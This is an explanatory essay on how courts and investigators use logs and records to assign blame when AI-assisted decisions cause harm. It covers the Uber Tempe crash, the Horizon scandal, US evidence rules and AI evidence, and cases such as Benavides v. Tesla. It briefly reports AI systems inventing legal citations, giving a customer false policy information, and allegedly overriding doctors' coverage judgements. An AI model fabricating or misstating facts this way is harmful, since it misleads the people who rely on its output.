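People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who knew the outcome judged it to have been more likely from the start, and they mostly did not realise that knowing it had influenced them. Bad outcomes also change how people judge medical care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review accounts of treatment that were identical except for whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

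A log strengthens hindsight bias because investigators start with the harm and work backward through the entries. They open one patient's file and see that the doctor accepted the draft in 11 seconds, already knowing that a cancer followed. They don't see the doctor's other 39 drafts from that day, some of which the doctor may have accepted in nine seconds without harming anyone. Each entry also looks like a chance to prevent the harm, although it was one of hundreds of routine events that day.

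The hospital could hide the outcome by giving independent doctors all 40 of that day's records without the later diagnoses and asking which reviews were careless. If they picked out this visit, the case against the doctor would be stronger. If they marked nearly all 40 or none, the 11 seconds would not distinguish this visit from the doctor's ordinary work, and investigators would have to ask whether that work was acceptable.

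### The fatal crash in Tempe

The best-documented example of a person blamed for failing to correct an automated system is Rafaela Vasquez. On the night of 18 March 2018, she sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself, with the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing Vasquez. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

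| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
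| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Car moving at 39 mph | Takes the wheel |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent needless hard braking. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could avoid the crash altogether.

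Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the system, but its log contained no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her personal phone had played a television programme throughout the trip. On the video, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she did so 23 times in the last three minutes.

Even so, the camera did not film what she was looking at. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her right knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that the company phone was on the passenger seat and her own was in her purse. The streaming records show that a phone was playing the programme, but not whether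 she was watching it. The difference matters for judging her employer's fault, because if she was reading work messages, her job may have created the distraction.

The recordings were also misleading about what she could have seen. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) recounts that Tempe's police chief first said the crash would have been hard to avoid, given how Herzberg "came from the shadows", but the police department later called it "entirely avoidable". The video the public saw was much darker than the street. Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, concluded that it probably did not depict events accurately and recommended an expert analysis of what someone in the driver's seat would have seen. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph spotted a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but that officer knew to look for someone.

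The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice and start reacting to Herzberg, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, calculated 1.8 seconds in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* by subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds Herzberg was clearly in view. By that calculation, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have stopped in time, and one who took two seconds would have hit her at a much lower speed.

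The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It added several contributing factors, and most of those under Uber's control would not appear in a second-by-second record:

- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the rest.
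- About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.
- Supervisors rarely looked at the cabin videos, although a review of some of them had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

Wired also reports that five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second operator back in each car. That email is better evidence of whether the crash was foreseeable than anything in the car's data.

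Polk's office decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for criminal liability for Uber, eight months before the NTSB published its report. Her letter gives no reasons. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, the dispute about the phones never went to trial. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash.

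Her lawyers also objected that the prosecutors had compared her with the driver of an ordinary car instead of someone monitoring an automated one. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, from the Arizona State Law Journal, also asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. Visual Expert, a website on perception and accidents, criticises the police for ignoring evidence that people perform worse when they supervise automation. It argues that the NTSB, which did discuss that evidence, contradicted its own analysis by putting Vasquez first among the causes. The objection has force for a lapse of a second or two, but less for looking down for a third of the drive, which a careful monitor would not do either.

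### Does the nearest person absorb the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had limited control, and that this protects the system and the companies behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Public accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding a situation that the equipment had misrepresented.

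Lopsided records like the hospital's can reinforce the pattern. In Tempe, investigators could time Vasquez's glances to a fraction of a second, but the car held no record of Uber's decision to remove the second operator. Still, Elish's argument concerns people with little control, and it doesn't imply that the nearest person is always innocent. Vasquez could have stopped or slowed the car if she had been watching. A better criticism of the Tempe criminal case is that it dealt only with her part.

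Many professionals would say that the reason to have a human involved is to check the AI's advice. People would have less reason to check it if following it were a complete excuse. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Courts have applied the same principle to lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

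The lawyers in New York could have looked up each case in minutes, and they were not under pressure to get through 40 briefs a day. Elish's concern and the professional duty therefore conflict less than they seem to. A duty to check is fair when the person has the means, time and authority to carry it out, but otherwise it mainly determines who gets the blame.

### Was it feasible to check?

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and suitable intentions. The hospital's doctor could change the plan, so the first condition holds. The second depends on how easily the doctor could reach the scan report, and the third depends on the doctor's fatigue and workload.

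Investigators can estimate the doctor's workload. Suppose the doctor received 40 drafts a day and needed 90 seconds to open and read each scan report. Checking them all would take an hour. If the hospital had allowed 20 minutes, the doctor could have checked only 13 drafts and would have had no way of knowing which ones needed checking. The appointment schedule, which is not part of the audit trail, would then be the most important document in the case against the hospital.

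The EU's AI Act puts some of this burden on organisations. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers must design those systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard their output. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A hospital that had no evidence of training or protected review time would struggle to show that it had complied.

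Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before it relies on either.

Hospitals could collect such evidence by planting errors, much as airports already use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags to see whether screeners notice. The tool could occasionally drop a finding from a draft, record whether the doctor caught it, and restore the finding before the plan took effect. If the hospital's doctors caught nine in ten planted omissions at their normal workload, accepting the patient's draft would look like a personal lapse. If they caught two in ten, the hospital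 would have known that its review step was failing, and it would be hard to argue that any competent doctor would have noticed the omission. The test has to come before the harm, because doctors who have heard about the patient's cancer will check more carefully.

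## Will a court accept the log, and what will it prove?

If the patient's claim goes to trial in a US federal court, the judge decides whether the jury may see the hospital's log (admissibility), and the jury decides how far to believe it (weight). The standards for admissibility are fairly low, and a log that meets them may still contain a wrong time or lack the most important entry. Patients usually bring malpractice claims in state courts, but most states have modelled their evidence rules on the Federal Rules of Evidence.

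### Relevance and authentication

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The 11 seconds easily meet that standard. Under Rule 403, the judge may still exclude them if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs their value as proof. The doctor's lawyers could argue that jurors will infer too much from so short a time, particularly if the doctor had opened the scan report earlier that morning. A judge would more likely admit both entries than exclude both.

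The hospital must then authenticate the log. Rule 901 requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the hospital says it is. A witness can provide this by describing the system that wrote the log and showing that it produces accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person's written certificate can replace that witness. It can certify that an accurate electronic system generated the record, under Rule 902(13), or that a copy matches the original data, usually by comparing their hashes, under Rule 902(14). The hospital must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record.

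A certificate does not settle whether the log is accurate. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts federal evidence rules, explains in its latest report, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), that certification covers authenticity and that the other side can still object that the output is unreliable. The doctor could accept that the log is genuine and argue that the clock started before the draft was visible. The hospital's records manager also could not certify the history of the prompt template, because the vendor's system holds it.

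### Which entries are hearsay?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so a record that software produces without human input is usually not hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant, charged with re-entering the United States illegally, said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates that an agent had recorded. A federal appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, though it would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. The court treated possible errors by the program as a matter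 for authentication.

In the hospital's log, the time at which the draft appeared resembles the automatic marker, and the doctor's typed note "scan report reviewed" resembles the handmade one. The click falls between the two, because it was simply an act if the button read "Accept" but arguably an assertion if it read "I have reviewed the scan report".

Whether an entry is hearsay also depends on who offers it and why. For example, a party's own statements are not hearsay when an opponent uses them against that party.

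| Entry | Who offers it, and to prove what | Hearsay? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reading "no follow-up needed" | The doctor, to prove what the tool displayed | No, because nobody is offering the advice as true |
| Times of display and click | The patient, to prove how quickly the doctor accepted | No, because software recorded them |
| Note "scan report reviewed" | The patient, to prove that the doctor knew of the nodule | No, because it is an opponent's statement |
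| The same note | The doctor, to prove that the review took place | Yes |
| Approval "tested on 500 reports" | The vendor, to prove that it tested the template | Yes |

A court can still admit the last two entries under Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time, and the organisation must have made and kept such records as a regular practice. But the judge can exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to accept a train driver's statement about a collision as a business record because the railway had taken it for litigation rather than for running trains. By the same reasoning, the vendor's approval from the day of the edit would probably qualify, but an account of the incident that the vendor wrote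 after a lawyer's letter probably would not.

### When a party offers the output as an opinion

A party needs no expert to introduce the draft if its only purpose is to show what the doctor saw. But if a party offers an AI system's output as a correct judgement, Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, applies. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. An expert who cited the confidence score of 0.93 as proof that the draft was probably sound would have to show how often drafts with that score had been right.

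Experts have already got into trouble by relying on chatbots. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, an expert said he had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his damages figures but could not remember what he had asked it. The court asked Copilot on three computers what a $250,000 investment would have grown to, and got three answers between about $948,000 and $951,000, a spread of only 0.3%. But nobody could check the expert's own exchange with the program. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, using ChatGPT to help write a report for a multimillion-dollar lawsuit hurt another expert.

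Rule 702 does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. Suppose the patient's lawyers ask a technician to run the original scan through a diagnostic program and tell the jury that the program found a probable cancer. The technician offers no opinion and may not know how the program works. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the rules committee's example was a malpractice case in which an AI report concluded that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

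### Proposed Rule 707

The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains that the published version would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if a witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet them.

Furman's report contains a revised version, which replaces "machine-generated evidence" with the product of "artificial intelligence". The party offering the evidence would have to prove that it:

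- will help the judge or jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

This would ordinarily require an expert, though in exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would need reasonable notice.

The explanatory note to the revised draft would make audit trails relevant to admissibility as well as weight. A judge would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If the diagnostic program's vendor had discarded the model version that produced the report, that would count against admitting the report. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find its method unreliable, unless an expert can show how the system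 was trained and that it makes few errors.

Supporters say the rule would close a loophole. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often functions as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

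Critics question both the need for the proposed federal evidence rule on AI and its wording. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. A witness whose hearing statement U.S. Courts (2026) published searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warns that the rule could encourage unreliable evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also noted that, read literally, the published wording would cover any computer printout.

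The revision meets the objection about printouts. Some worried that the rule would invite parties to drop their experts, but the law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns generative AI, whereas the committee's examples include facial recognition, and because courts rarely write rulings on evidence nobody objects to. But the rule would not have helped Robert Dillon, whom police arrested over the "93% match", because the rules of evidence do not apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant.

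Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that the existing exceptions would determine which ones courts admit. In the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he observes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Under Bellin's proposal, the doctor could still use the draft to show what the tool had displayed, but the vendor could not easily use it to show that the patient had needed no scan.

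Neither change is close to adoption. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish its revised rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium to consider whether a rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

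Utah has gone ahead with its own Rule 707, which took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026). Under Utah Legislature's *H.J.R. 26*, the rule covers output from systems that autonomously process data to produce an inference, prediction, classification or conclusion. On that definition, it would cover a diagnostic program's report but not a hospital's timestamps.

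### Making later edits visible

Even a log that a court admits may have changed since the day of the visit. One precaution is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. For a small example, let each entry be a time written as a number, and let H be the remainder after dividing by 997. The first entry, 104207, has no earlier hash to include, so its hash is 519. For the second entry, the software joins 519 and 104218 to make 519104218, whose hash is 216. Now suppose somebody changes the recorded time of the click to 10:45:18, so that the doctor's 11 seconds become more than three minutes.

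| Entry | Original hash | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07, draft appears | 519 | 519 |
| 10:42:18, doctor accepts (edited to 10:45:18) | 216 | 516 |
| 10:55:00, plan goes to the patient | 765 | 474 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain will get 516 for the second entry, see 216 stored beside it, and know that something has changed. The toy function is too weak for real use because a click at 10:52:15 would also give 216. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a way to find two texts with the same hash.

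Whoever keeps the log can defeat the check by replacing the stored hashes with 516 and 474, because the new chain is consistent from beginning to end. Sending a hash to someone outside the hospital makes such an edit detectable. If the hospital had sent 765 to a timestamping company that evening, a chain ending in 474 would expose the edit. An outside hash also exposes the deletion of the last entry, which would otherwise leave a valid shorter chain. It can't expose changes made before it was sent, so sending one daily would do little about a quick correction that afternoon, but it would expose an edit made 14 months later, when the patient's lawyers first wrote.

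A hash chain protects whatever the software writes, true or false. If a colleague used the doctor's login, the chain preserves the wrong name. If the software never recorded whether the doctor opened the scan report, the chain won't reveal the omission.

### How Horizon's records convicted subpostmasters

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal is the main warning that computer records can be wrong even when nobody has altered them. The Post Office runs many of its branches through self-employed managers called subpostmasters. In 1999 it began introducing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, which recorded counter transactions and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. Subpostmasters counted their cash regularly, and if they had less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office held them responsible for the difference. Some paid it from their savings. To be able to open the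 next day, others signed accounts stating that the cash was there, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

The Post Office prosecuted many of the subpostmasters itself. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, including cases brought by other prosecutors, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. An increase that large could have prompted someone to check the software for faults before concluding that hundreds of subpostmasters had turned to theft.

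A shortfall between the cash recorded and the cash counted may come from theft, an honest mistake or a software fault. In 2015, at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, a fault caused Horizon to record one £8,000 delivery of cash four times. The system expected £32,000, so it reported £24,000 missing. Prosecutors usually took Horizon's figure as correct, which left subpostmasters to explain the gap.

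Few could. In 2007, a judge in a civil case found that Horizon had been working properly and that Lee Castleton, who represented himself, owed about £26,000. Legal costs of more than £300,000 bankrupted him. In 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing £74,000 after a Fujitsu engineer gave expert evidence about Horizon, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013, the Post Office's own barrister advised that the engineer had failed to disclose faults he knew about.

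Fujitsu's witnesses said the company guarded against tampering by calculating checksums, short codes similar to hashes, when it archived transaction records and recalculating them when it retrieved the records for a case. Matching checksums showed that an archived file had not changed, but not that Horizon had recorded the transactions correctly or that the subpostmaster had made them.

The errors came to light mainly because 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued together and could afford experts. Their experts needed records that prosecutors had not relied on, namely Fujitsu's log of known errors and its reports of individual faults. The Post Office had resisted handing these over. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's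 knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the others in May 2024. The dispute has since spread to Capture, an earlier program. Lord Beamish said in a parliamentary debate that the first Capture case had gone to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

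Anyone sued over the drafting tool should therefore ask for more than the log of one visit. The closest equivalent to Fujitsu's error log would be the vendor's file of complaints from all its customers. If three other hospitals had reported missing nodules after the template change, lawyers for both the doctor and the patient would want those reports.

### The presumption that computers work

In English criminal cases until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a statement in a computer-produced document unless the party offering it showed that the computer had been operating properly. Christie (2023) recounts that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, provisionally proposed repeal in 1995 and recommended it in 1997. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office argued for the change. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless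 there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The party that ran the computer usually holds that evidence.

It is uncertain how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that its author, a journalist, knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. It may still have shaped what lawyers thought they had to prove. The old rule, section 69, was not demanding. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly. The Post Office could probably have found a witness to say the same about Horizon. Access to the error log would have helped the subpostmasters more than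 a return to section 69.

Reform has moved slowly. The government asked for evidence in January 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, responded by proposing that prosecutors should have to prove a system's reliability and that the level of scrutiny should depend on the type of system. In February 2026, according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, a minister said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion".

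On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Her amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, who apparently preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, and the presumption stayed in place. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records that ministers had long argued that a new burden of proof would hinder prosecutors, because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence. But in the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India are stricter about such evidence and their criminal courts still function.

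The presumption also applies in civil cases, according to Computer Weekly. In an English version of the hospital case, it would help the patient's lawyers prove the 11 seconds, and the doctor would need evidence that the clock was wrong. The presumption should not help the vendor prove that the draft was sound, because a tool that samples its answers can run as its makers intended and still give bad advice.

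### Conversations with chatbots

Chat records raise the same questions of authenticity and purpose. A user's messages are a person's statements, but an opponent can normally use them against the user. The chatbot's replies are machine output, and a party usually offers them to show what the user read, not that they were true. A screenshot is easy to fake, so the company's own record is better evidence. Furman's committee has drafted a rule that would require a party alleging an AI fabrication to produce some evidence of it. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding the draft back because few courts have yet faced the problem.

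Prosecutors have begun to use these records as evidence of what a person knew or intended. In October 2025 they charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. According to their complaint, he had asked ChatGPT whether someone is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes. The prosecutors suggested he was preparing an innocent explanation, but someone who feared he had caused a fire by accident might ask the same question. In February 2026 a New York federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his defence. If the hospital's doctor had asked a chatbot that evening whether a missed nodule could lead to a lawsuit, the patient's lawyers could seek the exchange as evidence of what the doctor knew.

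Proving that a chatbot's words caused harm is harder. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August and quoted his conversations with ChatGPT at length. Their complaint says that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, which bears on what the company could have known. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The transcripts can establish what he and ChatGPT wrote and how often. A court would also need evidence from his family, friends and doctors to find that he would have lived without ChatGPT's replies.

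Causation was simpler in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal case. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and he kept a screenshot. The tribunal accepted that he had relied on the answer and would not have bought the last-minute ticket at full price without it, and it awarded him about C$650 in damages. The screenshot proved what the chatbot had written, but the finding about what he would otherwise have done rested on his own account, which was consistent with his conduct.

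The patient's lawyers need a similar finding about the doctor, and the hospital's log may help them. Rule 406 allows evidence of a person's habits to show how that person acted on a particular occasion. If the log shows that the doctor accepted 200 drafts in a row without editing them, that would suggest carelessness. It would also make it very likely that the doctor would have accepted a correct draft for this patient, which would help prove that the vendor's bad draft made a difference.

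## What happens when the log is missing or the other side holds it?

A court can weigh only the records it receives, and in the hospital case the patient holds almost none of them. The hospital has the record of the click, the vendor has the templates, and the model company has the weights. Any of the three may become a defendant. They know what they stored and when they will delete it, while the patient has no reason to ask until the cancer appears 14 months after the visit. American courts address this imbalance mainly by requiring the parties to hand over what they have. The European Union's new product liability law requires narrower disclosure but adds presumptions that favour the injured person.

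### Discovery in American courts

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents, data and sworn answers from the other. In federal courts, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows discovery of anything relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. The patient's lawyers could ask the vendor for both templates, its test reports and complaints from other hospitals. They could subpoena the model company if it were not a defendant. If a company objects that its templates are trade secrets, the court will usually still make it hand them over but limit who may read them.

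Discovery normally starts only after a plausible complaint, which the patient has to write without seeing the defendants' files. The patient can do this here because the medical record contains both the scan report that lists the nodule and the plan that omits it. A rejected job applicant has a harder task because they may not know that software ranked the applications.

A party must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A lawyer's letter creates that expectation, and an internal report of the missed nodule might create it earlier. From then on, the hospital and the vendor must suspend routine deletion of those records. Before then, they may delete them unless another law or a contract forbids it.

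### What a court may assume about lost data

Spoliation is the destruction or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. For electronic data in federal cases, Rule 37(e) sets out what a judge can do about it. The patient's lawyers would have to get through these steps:

1. The vendor should have preserved the data because it expected, or was already in, a lawsuit.
2. The data were lost because the vendor did not take reasonable steps to keep them.
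3. Nobody can restore the data or replace them from another source.
4. If the loss harms the patient's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the lawyers tell the jury about the loss.
5. Only if the vendor intended to deprive the patient of the data may the judge presume that they were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the vendor.

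Even gross carelessness does not satisfy the last step. Before this version of the rule took effect in 2015, some federal courts allowed the presumption when a party negligently lost evidence. Some state courts, including New York's, still do, which matters for malpractice claims.

If the vendor deleted its logs after six months, the entry for the visit would be gone before the vendor had any reason to expect a lawsuit, and the patient's lawyers would fail at the first step. If the vendor instead kept logs for 18 months, received a letter in the fifteenth month and let the automatic deletion run, the patient would get through the first two steps but would still have to prove intent to get the presumption.

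Intent can be proved when a company keeps a deletion policy running despite a lawsuit. In Epic Games's antitrust case against Google, Google had let employees decide whether to save internal chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. The judge found that Google meant to keep the chats out of the litigation, and he told the jury it could infer that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023.

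### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

After a serious crash, a Tesla can send the company a "collision snapshot" of video and sensor data. In one case, a highway patrol investigator testified that a Tesla lawyer had advised him on how to word his request for data, and that the material he received did not include the Autopilot records. Tesla later told the families' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the families then turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who examined a copy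 of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer. He found traces showing that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla afterwards found the data on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had handled the matter clumsily but had hidden nothing on purpose.

Both sides could use the recovered log. It confirmed that Autopilot was steering and that the car gave no urgent warning to take over before the impact. According to the families' expert, it also showed that the system stayed on even though the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering. Tesla stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that he had admitted looking away.

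On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge refused Tesla's request to set the verdict aside. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

The jurors could see what was in the snapshot, so they did not have to presume anything about it. Rule 37(e) would have been little use to the families anyway, since it covers data that nobody can restore, and this data had been on Tesla's servers all along. The families succeeded because the car's memory chip had survived and somebody outside Tesla could read it. A patient whose doctor used a hosted drafting tool has no such chip. If the vendor says it kept nothing, the patient's best chance of contradicting it is a matching request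 in the model company's records.

### Records behind insurance denials

Health insurers also hold the evidence of their own decisions. In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company cut off payment based on its predictions and overrode the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides staff, and that coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people.

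According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, and those who did won more than 90% of the time. That would be two appeals per 1,000 denials. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so the 90% figure is poor evidence about the other 998 denials. Finding the error rate would require reviewing a random sample of denials, which only UnitedHealth could supply.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the question became who or what had made them. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a broad set of internal documents on nH Predict and how the company used it. A patient's claim file would probably show a denial under a clinician's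 name, but policies, staff targets and training materials can show whether that clinician was free to disagree with the prediction.

In an earlier case, disclosure revealed how the program itself had been built. Idaho had used a formula to set the budgets of people with disabilities in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. When some of their budgets dropped, the state first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, but a federal court ordered it to do so. The plaintiffs' experts then found that the state had built the formula on a data set from which it had thrown out about two-thirds of the records as faulty, which no log of an individual decision would have shown. In 2016 the judge held that the system violated the recipients' right to due process.

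Records sometimes become public without court action. In March 2023, ProPublica reported from Cigna's internal documents that the insurer's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. When policyholders in California sued that year, they already had this average, which no single patient's file could have shown.

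### The EU's new product liability law

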